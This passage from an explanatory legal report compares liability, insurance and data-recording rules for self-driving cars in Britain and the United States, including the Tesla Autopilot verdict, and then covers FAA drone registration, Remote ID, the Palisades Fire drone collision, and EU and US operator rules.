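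Regulations reserving certain marketing terms for authorised cars will take effect on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. This should protect non-expert buyers in particular, because someone who believes a driver-assistance system is self-driving may stop watching the road while still legally responsible for the driving.

### Was the car driving itself?

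The British scheme depends heavily on whether the self-driving system was on when the accident happened. The table shows what would change for the plumber and the cyclist.

| | Car driving itself | Plumber driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's claim | Against the insurer, without proof of fault | Only if she shows that he drove carelessly |
| Plumber's own injuries | The insurer normally pays | Not covered if he caused the accident, unless he bought extra cover |
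| Prosecution for bad driving | He is normally immune | Possible |
| Insurer's chance of recovering its money | Perhaps from the manufacturer or self-driving entity | Poor if he alone was at fault |

The plumber has good reasons to say the car was driving. The insurer's interests are mixed, because blaming the car would require the insurer to pay for his injuries but might let it recover the money from the manufacturer. If he is prosecuted, he has to prove he was the user-in-charge at the time, and he probably can't do that from memory alone.

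The 2024 Act deals with part of this problem by requiring each authorisation to specify how the system switches on and off, but someone must still have recorded when it did so. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies whose four-year review led to the Act, recommended that cars store the date, time and location whenever self-driving starts or stops, the car issues a transition demand, or it detects a collision. They wanted the data kept for 39 months, which covers the three years people normally have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the records.

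The government accepted the recommendation on storage in 2022. The Department for Transport is relying mainly on United Nations guidelines for the technical details, but the draft guidelines set no minimum period for keeping the data, so the department is considering a British requirement of 39 months. The cost of storing and securing the basic record, a line of text for each event, should be modest.

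### Who can see the data?

Insurers can use recorded data only if they have access to it. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, a law firm's commentary on the 2018 Act, pointed out that the Act did not cover either recording the data or access to it. The government appears to have left these out because it did not want to adopt a position that later international rules might contradict.

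The Law Commissions proposed a legal duty for whoever controls the data to give insurers what they need to decide claims fairly and accurately. Parliament left that duty out of the 2024 Act and instead gave ministers the power to require self-driving entities and operators to share data, including with insurers. The Department for Transport says it accepts the Commissions' recommendation, but says only that it "will consider" making disclosure compulsory where necessary. Without a duty, insurers would have to negotiate access with each company that holds the data, sometimes the same company they want to recover money from.

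Manufacturers generally support sharing data to establish liability, but they want the amount to be proportionate, and some of the data may reveal trade secrets. Insurers want more, including location data and data that would help them set prices. Location data can show whether a car was outside its permitted area, but it also shows where the owner has been. Compulsory access seems well justified for the few facts needed to decide a claim, but less so for continuous data about how people travel.

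### What will insurance cost?

Insurers will have to pay for accidents in which nobody was careless, and for injuries to people who would otherwise have been driving. As in Germany, they will pass on to owners, through premiums, whatever they cannot recover from manufacturers. Fewer accidents could offset these costs, but insurers have little experience to help them predict how many there will be, and may charge more while they are uncertain.

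The government has not directly answered this objection. Better access to data should make it easier for insurers to recover money and set prices, but the Department for Transport did not prepare an impact assessment for its call for evidence, and asked respondents what costs and benefits the insurance rules would bring. Under the 2018 Act, as amended by the 2024 Act, the Secretary of State must report within two years of the first authorisation on whether the insurance arrangements are adequate. If the first car is authorised in late 2027, that report may not appear until late 2029.

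## United States: owner statutes meet cars with no driver

In the United States, who pays for a crash depends mostly on state law. Some states make a car's owner pay when a borrower drives it carelessly, which gives the victim a second person to claim from, usually an insured one. An American owner normally pays only if somebody drove badly, whereas a German keeper pays because the car caused harm in operation. It is unclear how the American rule applies to a car with nobody in it.

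### Paying for someone else's driving

Suppose a nurse in Buffalo lends her car to her brother, who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Under the older common law, the pedestrian could claim only from the brother, because lending a car did not by itself make the owner responsible. New York's legislature changed this rule in 1924 because it was harsh on victims, according to a case summary in the New York Appellate Digest.

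The present version is section 388 of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*. It makes every owner liable for death, injury and property damage caused by the negligence of "any person using or operating" the car with the owner's express or implied permission. The brother need not have been running an errand for the nurse. The section sets no upper limit on the owner's liability, and it requires the nurse's insurance policy to cover it. Because her liability is vicarious, the pedestrian still has to prove that the brother was careless.

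The Supreme Court of Florida made that state's rule in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), a case about a man injured by a company's car. The company conceded that the driver had been negligent and disputed only whether it had to pay. The court held that a car, though almost harmless when parked, is a "dangerous instrumentality" on the road, like a locomotive. It also held that an owner who entrusts a car to somebody else must answer for that person's negligence.

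The court relied heavily on statistics. A legal writer had argued that cars were not dangerous because they killed only five people in Chicago in 1905. The court answered with figures for Cook County in 1919, when cars killed 420 people and railroads killed 208.

California's *Vehicle Code section 17150*, as reproduced by Public.Law, is much like New York's statute, but California limits what the owner owes. Florida's legislature has also limited what private individuals owe when they lend out their cars.

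| State | Most that a private owner owes for a borrower's careless driving |
|---|---|
| New York | No limit in the statute |
| Florida | $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per accident and $50,000 for property, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses if the borrower has less than $500,000 of insurance |
| California | $15,000 per injured person, $30,000 per accident and $5,000 for property |

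The Florida figures come from the Florida Senate's *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024). If the brother had no insurance and the pedestrian had lost $900,000 in wages and medical bills, a Florida owner could owe her up to $600,000, while the same owner in California would owe $15,000. The California limits date from 1967, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 17151*, and prices have risen roughly tenfold since. *Senate Bill No. 1107* (2022, LegiScan) revised California's insurance minimums but did not change the owner's limits.

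These limits apply only to liability for the borrower's mistakes. If the nurse knew her brother was drunk when she gave him the keys, the pedestrian could sue her for her own negligence, and neither state's limits would protect her.

### Rental companies

In 2005, Congress exempted companies in the business of renting or leasing vehicles from these rules. Under the Graves Amendment (*Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, GovInfo), such a company is not liable merely because it owns the car. It remains liable for its own negligence or criminal wrongdoing, for example if it rents out a car it knows has failing brakes. States can still require rental companies to carry insurance.

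A robotaxi company would probably struggle to use this exemption, because it sells a ride and keeps control of the car. It is less clear whether private owners who rent out their cars through an app could use it. *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Turo customers have been able to book cars equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, since October 2026. Someone who rents out ten such cars is plainly in the rental business. The nurse, who rents out her only car for two weekends a year, might not be, and could then be liable for a stranger's driving.

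### Does software count as a driver?

Suppose the nurse instead owns a fully autonomous car and sends it, empty, to collect her brother. It runs the same red light and hits the same pedestrian. The New York and California statutes require negligence by a person using or operating the car, and software is not ordinarily a person in law. The nurse is arguably using the car, but it is hardly careless to send out a car that its manufacturer says can drive safely. Her brother was only waiting to be picked up.

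The pedestrian's lawyer could argue that the manufacturer is the person operating the car. A company counts as a person for most legal purposes, and the manufacturer's software was driving with the nurse's permission. If a court agreed, the nurse would be liable for the manufacturer's negligence, which would give the pedestrian an insured local defendant. She would still have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, whereas a German victim can leave that dispute to the insurer.

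Florida's courts have more freedom to adapt their doctrine because judges created it. The 1920 judgment describes it as an old principle that judges had already extended from fire, floodwater and poisons to firearms and trains. A driverless car in a town is dangerous for much the same reasons as a car with a driver. But the doctrine also requires negligence by the person entrusted with the car, and the nurse has entrusted hers to nobody, unless the manufacturer counts as that person.

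The same judgment offers another possible route. The court distinguished cars from wild animals and explosives, which can hurt people without anyone operating them. A driverless car can leave the garage by itself, so it fits the canary comparison rather badly. Treating it more like a wild animal could support strict liability. This is speculative, and Florida's courts have given little guidance. In June 2026, Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported decision from any Florida court on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous car.

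If a Florida court made the nurse pay, the state's limits on an owner's liability might not protect her. They cover an owner who "loans" a car to a "permissive user", and she has lent hers to no one. She could therefore owe more for the software's mistake than for one her brother made while borrowing the car. The legislature probably did not intend this, but it wrote the limits for human borrowers.

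Sellwood (2017), in *The Road to Autonomy*, argued that owners should not have to pay for harm caused by cars that can drive themselves anywhere. She argued that making owners strictly liable for every choice such a car made would raise the cost of owning one and discourage people from buying a product that could prevent most crashes. In the long run, she would hold the car itself liable, through a legal structure similar to a corporation's.

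The objection is weaker if autonomous cars crash much less often, because liability for rare accidents is cheap to insure. A study by Waymo, the robotaxi company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. But Waymo maintained those cars itself, and a private owner's car with worn tyres may do worse. Sellwood's alternative also needs funding. A car has no savings, so somebody would have to insure it, most obviously the owner.

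### Tickets and damages

Several states have passed laws that define who counts as the operator of a driverless car. Legislators wrote most of these laws to settle who must obey traffic rules, and the laws contain much less about who compensates an injured person.

Florida has changed who counts as the operator of an autonomous car. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) made the operator the person who switched on the autonomous technology, even if that person was not in the car. The current text, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (Florida Senate, 2024), makes the driving system the operator, but only for the chapter on traffic law. The chapter that contains the limits on owners' liability still defines an operator as a person "in actual physical control" of the vehicle, so the driving system is not an operator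 there.

Texas used to treat the owner of the driving system as the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the system the operator and requires the ticket to go to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial vehicle, to the company with state authorisation. If the nurse lived in Austin and her car ran a red light without her seeing it, she would receive the ticket.

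Paying the ticket would not make the nurse liable for the pedestrian's injuries. The 2025 law drops the word "solely" and makes the system the operator for purposes "including" traffic compliance, so her lawyer could argue that the system was the operator for the injury claim too. That would help the nurse but leave the pedestrian with an operator that has no money. Another Texas bill from 2025, HB 5117, addressed this problem by proposing to treat the driving system's manufacturer as the operator solely for deciding liability after a collision, according to LegiPlex.

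California defines the operator of an autonomous car as whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if nobody does, whoever engages the technology, according to Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future*. The nurse, as the owner who sent the car out, would be the operator, but the pedestrian would still have to show that sending it out was careless. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI acted autonomously, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their claim.

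Texas also supervises companies more closely than private owners. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver needs state authorisation. It must give the emergency services a plan that explains how to reach a support specialist while the car is operating. If one of its cars endangers the public, the state can suspend the authorisation, though normally only after giving the company time to fix the problem.

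None of this applies to personal use, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). The statute's wording does require every automated vehicle to have a recording device, insurance and the ability to stop safely after a failure. But the nurse would not need anyone on call, and if her car kept running red lights, the state would have no authorisation to suspend. Germany and Britain require trained or licensed supervision for the same journey, while Texas in effect leaves supervision to a non-expert who may be at work when the car fails.

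### Teslas that still need a driver

So far this gap is mostly theoretical, because the system Tesla sells to private owners still needs a driver. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes, but it is a Level 2 system, and the driver remains responsible throughout. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on it about 95% of the time. Tesla used to check that drivers touched the steering wheel, but now uses a camera inside the car to check that they are watching the road.

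TechSpot also reported that prosecutors charged a driver with manslaughter after a Tesla with the system engaged crashed into a house in Texas.

Tesla now expects to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Owners would first have to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages, which covers small parts of six metropolitan areas. Tesla has also said that private customers may receive its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, by the end of 2026. But they would not be able to use it, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026).

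Joining the fleet would solve part of the supervision problem, since Tesla would run the service, but it might also make the old owner rules apply again. Tesla already operates robotaxis in Miami, Orlando and Tampa. A Florida owner who handed her car to Tesla would be entrusting it to a company to operate on public roads, which looks much closer to the 1920 case than sending out the empty car herself. If Tesla ran the service negligently, an injured pedestrian could try to claim from the owner too. The owner might reply that the Graves Amendment protects her because she was renting the car to Tesla, but she would first have to show that she was in the rental business. An owner thinking of joining would want Tesla to promise in writing to cover such claims.

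### Drivers who may be unable to supervise

For now, American law relies on the person in the driver's seat, and some of Tesla's advertising targets people who may find supervision difficult. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a July 2026 Tesla video in which a 93-year-old woman in San Diego uses the system to run errands and visit her family. In March, Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old and wrote that the software "can give you back your freedom." Tesla warns on its support pages that none of the features can replace an attentive driver.

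Supervising the system means noticing when the car is about to make a mistake and correcting it in time. A University of Iowa study cited by Osmonbekov found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes involving right turns and in crashes at traffic signals. The researchers suggested that poorer eyesight, stiffness and slower reactions might explain this. Federal regulators are investigating Teslas that ran red lights with the system engaged. They initially identified six crashes, four of which injured people, and are examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

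Brian White, an injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Angel Reyes, another injury lawyer, objected to marketing a system that needs a capable supervisor to drivers who can't drive safely without it. Such lawyers have an interest in suing Tesla, but both points are sound, though the evidence does not settle whether older drivers are worse off with the system. The Iowa study measured crash risk, not supervision, and an 87-year-old who brakes late may be safer in a car that usually brakes for her. The fair comparison is with the same person driving unaided, or taking a taxi instead.

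The law is easier to criticise. If the software runs a red light and the 93-year-old reacts too slowly, she is still the driver, and her age will not normally lower the standard of care she must meet. A British user-in-charge would normally be immune from prosecution if an authorised car ran the light. The American driver is in the car, so she isn't an absent owner, but she may be no better able to prevent the crash than if she had stayed at home.

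### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A manufacturer can be liable even when the driver is also responsible. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a more basic driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to the Insurance Journal (2026).

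In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and left most of the blame with McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks this into $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

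Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July asking the court to vacate the verdict. They object to the size of the punitive award and to what they see as a new duty to fit cars with features that are not industry standard. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the judgment reversed or, failing that, punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation.

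The verdict matters for non-expert owners because the jury blamed Tesla even though McGee had plainly stopped watching the road. A 93-year-old driver who was watching but reacted too slowly might have a stronger case for shifting part of the blame. But the victims waited more than six years for a verdict and must still wait for the appeal. Few people with a broken leg and a wrecked bicycle could find a lawyer willing to fight Tesla for that long. The punitive award puts far more pressure on Tesla to change its product than the compensation does, but it is also more likely to be reduced or overturned on appeal.

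### Missouri's argument over special rules

Legislators could avoid some of this litigation by deciding in advance who is liable. Missouri considered doing so in 2026 in two House bills, HB 2069 and HB 2208, that would allow driverless cars on its roads. Waymo, which wants to start a taxi service in St. Louis, lobbied for the bills and said they would provide regulatory certainty (St. Louis Post-Dispatch, 2026). Mothers Against Drunk Driving also supported them because driverless cars could prevent deaths caused by impaired drivers (Missourinet, *Will Missouri legalize driverless vehicles on its streets and highways?*, 2026).

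Opponents said the cars still needed a lot of human help and performed badly in ice and snow. A Missouri House committee summary lists members of the Teamsters union and the state's association of trial attorneys among those who testified against the bill.

Missouri's original bills did not create special liability rules, but a later House version combined them and added provisions assigning liability for product defects and for negligence in operating the car. In its testimony, *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, supported legalising the cars but opposed the new provisions. It argued that courts could adapt existing law, that nobody had shown this law to be inadequate, and that dozens of states had allowed driverless cars without such rules. It added that legislators could fix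 specific gaps if lawsuits revealed them, and that special rules written too early might create uncertainty and slow a technology that seems to prevent injuries.

The testimony accepts that the provisions have a good aim, which is to get the responsible companies to compensate injured people. The case for acting early is that the wording of older laws already leaves a gap. A statute that requires negligence by a person does not clearly cover an empty car, and a victim should not have to pay for years of litigation to find out whether it does. Waiting does fairly little harm while most driverless cars belong to companies like Waymo, which are easy to identify and can pay compensation. It will harm victims more once private individuals own such cars, because the first people injured by those cars will have to bring the test cases.

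The House passed HB 2069 on March 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate, but FastDemocracy's *Establishes provisions relating to autonomous vehicles* (2025) lists no Senate vote.

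## Drone registration in the United States: finding the owner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number by radio and keeps a register that links the number to an owner. The number works like a car's license plate, which usually leads to an owner, though an injured person may still struggle to find out who has to pay. Drones broadcast the number because nobody on the ground can read a number on a drone 300 feet up, and most flights are over in about half an hour.

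Registration helps identify a drone's owner, but it does not make the owner liable or require them to carry insurance. A victim who finds the owner normally still has to prove negligence, and even then the owner may be unable to pay.

### What owners must register

Drone registration rules depend on why somebody flies. Part 107, the FAA's main set of rules for small drones, generally covers commercial flights such as filming weddings or inspecting roofs. Owners must register every drone they fly under Part 107, but people who fly only for fun don't have to register the lightest ones, according to the FAA's *Section 2. Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS)*. The FAA's *How to Register Your Drone* lists the fees.

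| | Recreational | Part 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones the owner must register | Those above 0.55 pounds (250 grams) | All, whatever they weigh |
| Fee | $5 for all the owner's drones | $5 for each drone |
| Registration number | One for all the owner's drones | A different one for each drone |
| Valid for | Three years | Three years |

Owners register online and must be at least 13 years old. An older person must register a younger child's drone. The owner must attach the registration number to the drone, and failing to register can in theory lead to up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*.

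### *Taylor v. Huerta*

Hobbyists briefly did not have to register their drones because of a dispute over the FAA's powers. In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. The agency nevertheless introduced registration for hobby drones in December 2015, after a rise in safety incidents. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in Washington, D.C., challenged the rule in court.

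The FAA argued that registration was not really a new rule and that it served the 2012 law's purpose of improving aviation safety. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments on May 19, 2017. According to Lawfare's summary, the court found that the new requirements, fees and penalties amounted to a new regulatory scheme. The court's opinion, *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (Kavanaugh, 2017), left Congress to decide whether to change the ban on new rules.

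Congress restored the registration rules that December, in its annual defence bill, after hobbyists had been free of the duty for about seven months. Rupprecht Law, the website of a lawyer who took part in the challenge, quotes the clause, and the same appeals court acknowledged the change in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2018). The original case settled only who could impose registration, and the judges did not have to decide whether it made anyone safer.

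### How Remote ID works

The registration number on a drone can help identify its owner if the drone crashes and somebody picks it up. Remote ID, which the FAA describes as a "digital license plate", is meant to help when a drone causes damage, such as breaking a greenhouse window, and flies away.

A drone with Remote ID broadcasts a message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth at least once a second. The message contains a unique identifier, the time, and the drone's position, altitude and speed. If the manufacturer built Remote ID into the drone, the message also gives the position of the controller, and therefore of the pilot. The owner of an older drone can attach a small transmitter called a broadcast module, which gives the takeoff location instead of the controller's position. Drones without either may fly only in approved areas, such as some model flying clubs' fields.

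The gardener can receive the message on a phone if she is within range and running a suitable app. She would see a number and a position on a map but no name, because the broadcast contains no personal information, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. If the pilot is standing in the next field, the gardener could walk over and complain. Otherwise she needs help from the authorities, since the FAA does not generally let the public see who owns a drone.

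A police officer with a drone's Remote ID number had to ask an FAA agent to look it up, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In January 2024 the FAA had 25 such agents nationwide, who also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air. They typically answered within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this would significantly delay their response. GAO also found that local police knew little about Remote ID.

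Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users look up a registration directly, according to GAO's updates on its recommendations. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out and has no direct access. In March 2026 the FAA showed state and local police an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby, but it is unclear how many police departments use it. Homeland Security had planned to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open.

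### Where the chain breaks

A drone's broadcast is useless unless someone receives it. The FAA proposed that drones also report their positions over the internet, which would have made the data much easier to collect but could also have created a record of where every hobbyist flies. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2021 because of technical difficulties and cybersecurity concerns.

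The United States has no unified network of receivers to make up for this. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, cites an estimate from Pierce Aerospace, which makes receivers, that the signal reaches about three nautical miles in cities and suburbs and seven in the countryside. Weather, terrain and interference affect the range. If the gardener finds the broken glass an hour later and nobody nearby recorded the signal, she can't learn anything from Remote ID.

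Some drones do not broadcast Remote ID. SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking technology, examined drones from seven manufacturers in early 2024 and found no evidence that any SwellPro drone supported it, according to ASDNews (2024). An EXO drone advertised as having built-in Remote ID sent no signal and had no serial number on the drone, the controller or the packaging. SkySafe has an interest in showing that drones are hard to track, and manufacturers may have fixed some of these faults since. Still, a buyer with no technical knowledge would have been unlikely to notice that the transmitter did not work.

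An owner can move one broadcast module between several drones. The number it broadcasts would still identify the owner but might not show which drone broke the greenhouse.

The register can also fail after somebody has received the signal. If the owner never registered, the FAA has no name on file. Investigators might trace the serial number through the manufacturer and the shop, but that is much slower than a lookup. If the owner sold the drone and nobody updated the register, the number leads to the seller, who may not remember the buyer. If the owner lent the drone to a neighbour, the number leads to the owner, who may not have been flying it when it hit the greenhouse.

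People who intend to break the law have good reasons not to register their drones or broadcast Remote ID. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID could still help the FBI in such cases by separating registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose. This would work well if nearly all innocent owners complied, but if many don't, an unregistered drone probably belongs to someone who has merely neglected to register it.

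### Do owners comply?

The available figures suggest that many owners do not comply fully, but none gives a reliable compliance rate. In 2023 the FAA estimated that Americans had about 1.69 million recreational drones and 727,000 commercial ones at the end of 2022. In April 2025 the register held 456,169 recreational registrations and 415,095 under Part 107, according to ASSURE.

One recreational registration can cover a dozen drones, and the lightest drones need none, so the gap in recreational registrations doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of hobby drones are unregistered. The gap in commercial registrations is harder to explain because each commercial drone needs its own. Registrations that expired after three years may account for part of it. The FAA also based its estimates on registration data, so they are not an independent count of the drones people fly.

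Since September 2023, owners have had to add the serial number of their drone or Remote ID module to the register. The FAA held off enforcing Remote ID until March 2024, partly because modules were scarce. ASSURE found that more than a year after that, only half of Part 107 registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, or about 40% of all registrations.

These percentages measure what owners entered in the register. Some of the other drones may broadcast properly even though their owners never updated the entry, and some may fly only in the approved areas. But an entry does not prove that the transmitter works. The true rate could be well above or below 40%.

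The ASSURE researchers also placed Remote ID receivers near airports and analysed more than 5,000 flights, mostly in Indiana and Florida. They found flights above the FAA's general limit of 400 feet and recorded the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. Most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, so an answer from the FAA 48 hours later could help the police investigate a flight but not stop it. The receivers could detect only drones that were broadcasting, so the researchers couldn't tell how many weren't. To find out, they would need to detect drones another way, such as by radar, and check how many also sent a Remote ID signal.

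Some of the same researchers had earlier used a receiver near Daytona Beach to detect drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer. Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* reports that most of the drones they detected in controlled airspace lacked the required permission to fly there, and that a third flew too high. The study predates Remote ID and did not measure registration, but it suggests that many pilots ignored or did not know the rules, and such people may also be slow to register.

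Enforcement records do not supply the missing information. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the FAA identify and obtain the data it needed to evaluate its enforcement against small drones. Even a complete count of fines would leave out pilots who were never found.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On January 9, 2025, during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, a hobby drone collided with a firefighting aircraft. The drone's pilot was Peter Akemann, a computer game developer from Culver City. He launched the DJI Mini 3 Pro from the roof of a parking structure, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025). He wanted to see the fire damage but lost sight of the drone, and the authorities found no sign that he meant to hit anything (KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced*).

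The government of Quebec had supplied the aircraft, a Super Scooper, which drops water on fires. Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* reports that the drone was in restricted airspace and made a fist-sized hole in the plane's wing. The plane was out of service for about five days during one of the worst fires in the city's history.

The collision destroyed the drone, but the FBI had pieces of it. DroneXL (2025) published a photograph of them in an evidence bag. It is unclear how investigators traced the pieces to Akemann, or whether the register or Remote ID helped.

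Akemann may not have needed to register the drone. A Mini 3 Pro with its standard battery weighs just under 250 grams, so a hobbyist can normally fly it without registration or Remote ID. The exemption covers only people who follow the recreational rules, and Akemann arguably lost it by entering restricted airspace. But a person who doesn't expect to break the rules has no reason to register in case he does. The weight limit spares many owners of small drones some paperwork, but it also exempts a type of drone that can put a hole in a plane.

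If the drone was broadcasting, its signal could have shown where Akemann was standing while he was still on the roof. Police nearby would have needed a receiver and a reason to check it. They would not have needed the register, which is an advantage of broadcasting the pilot's position as well as a number.

Akemann agreed in January to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*. In September Judge Michael Fitzgerald, citing the need for deterrence, sentenced him to 14 days in prison, two weeks less than prosecutors had requested. The sentence also included 30 days of home confinement, two years of supervised release and community service.

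Fitzgerald fined Akemann $9,500 and ordered him to pay $147,000 in restitution. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that the restitution covered repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County had paid Quebec for the plane. Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025) put the expected bill at about $65,000 when Akemann agreed to plead guilty.

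The outcome was fairly good for the victims, since investigators found the pilot, Akemann, within weeks and the court ordered him to cover the losses. Much of this depended on what he hit and who he was. The FBI will not investigate a broken greenhouse, and a student flying the same drone could have caused the same damage and been unable to pay for it. Akemann was also flying the drone himself, so nobody had to ask whether the owner or somebody else was responsible for the flight.

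### Part 108: from a pilot to an organisation

American rules generally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight, which Akemann failed to do. Companies that want to deliver parcels or inspect long pipelines need special approval to fly out of sight. Such approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general (summarised in McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, 2025). The inspector general also audited BEYOND, an FAA programme for developing such flights, which recorded 70,563 flights in its first phase. The audit found progress but said the FAA could do more to meet the programme's goals and improve its data analysis (Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*). These figures do not show whether owners register their drones.

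AUVSI, the drone industry's association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that case-by-case waivers have made it hard to expand flights beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed permanent rules for these flights, called Part 108. The rules would allow them at up to 400 feet, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including cargo, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Part 107 covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds.

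Under Part 107, the remote pilot, who flies the drone or watches over its flight, is directly responsible for it. This suits one person with one drone better than a company whose software flies dozens of drones while a few employees watch a screen. Part 108 would put the main responsibility on the organisation that holds the FAA's permit or certificate. It would have to appoint an operations supervisor, who oversees the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights and can intervene. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

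The FAA's proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), would also require manufacturers to declare that their drones meet technical standards. Companies that provide outside services to manage drone traffic would need certification.

Suppose a pharmacy's delivery drone had broken the gardener's greenhouse. She could complain to the organisation without working out which employee was watching the flight. The organisation would be easier to find than a hobbyist and more likely to have money, and the FAA could act against its permit. The customer who ordered the delivery would have no duties, much like a passenger in a robotaxi. European rules already require the person or body responsible for a drone to register separately from its pilot, even for many hobby flights.

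Part 108 is mainly a safety rule, so the gardener's claim for damages would still depend on state law. If a flight coordinator had been careless, the organisation would normally be liable as the employer. If no one had been careless and a software error had caused the harm, she might have to prove that the drone was defective.

The proposal would also place new burdens on people outside the organisation. Pilots of crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their positions would sometimes have to give way to drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). They would keep priority near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened the proposal for comments on this point in January 2026. GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

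As of December 3, 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since July 10. The law requires the FAA to issue it by December 7, but the agency published the Part 108 proposal almost a year late. In May the FAA told GAO that the final rule would also set out how to provide real-time, networked data on drone locations, which the agency had declined to require when it adopted Remote ID.

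## European and British drone rules: separating the operator from the pilot

Part 108 would make organisations answer for flights that their employees only monitor. The European Union has divided responsibility in a similar way since the end of 2020. Its rules separate the drone operator, who is the person or body responsible for the drone, from the remote pilot. Britain kept the scheme after leaving the EU and has since changed parts of it. Under both versions, an operator can know very little about flying as long as the pilot is competent.

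### What the operator and the pilot must do

Suppose a roofer in Cologne buys a drone to photograph chimneys and has her apprentice fly it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), she is the operator and he is the remote pilot. If she flew it herself, she would be both.

The roofer must choose a pilot for each flight, make sure that pilot has the right training and knows the manufacturer's instructions, and draw up procedures suited to the risk. The apprentice must check the drone and its surroundings before take-off, keep the drone in sight, and end the flight if it endangers anyone. He must not fly drunk, ill or exhausted.

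The operator can carry out nearly all of their duties before take-off, so they don't need to be on site while the pilot flies the drone. If the drone hits a passer-by, an investigator can ask separately whether the operator sent out an untrained pilot and whether the pilot was paying attention.

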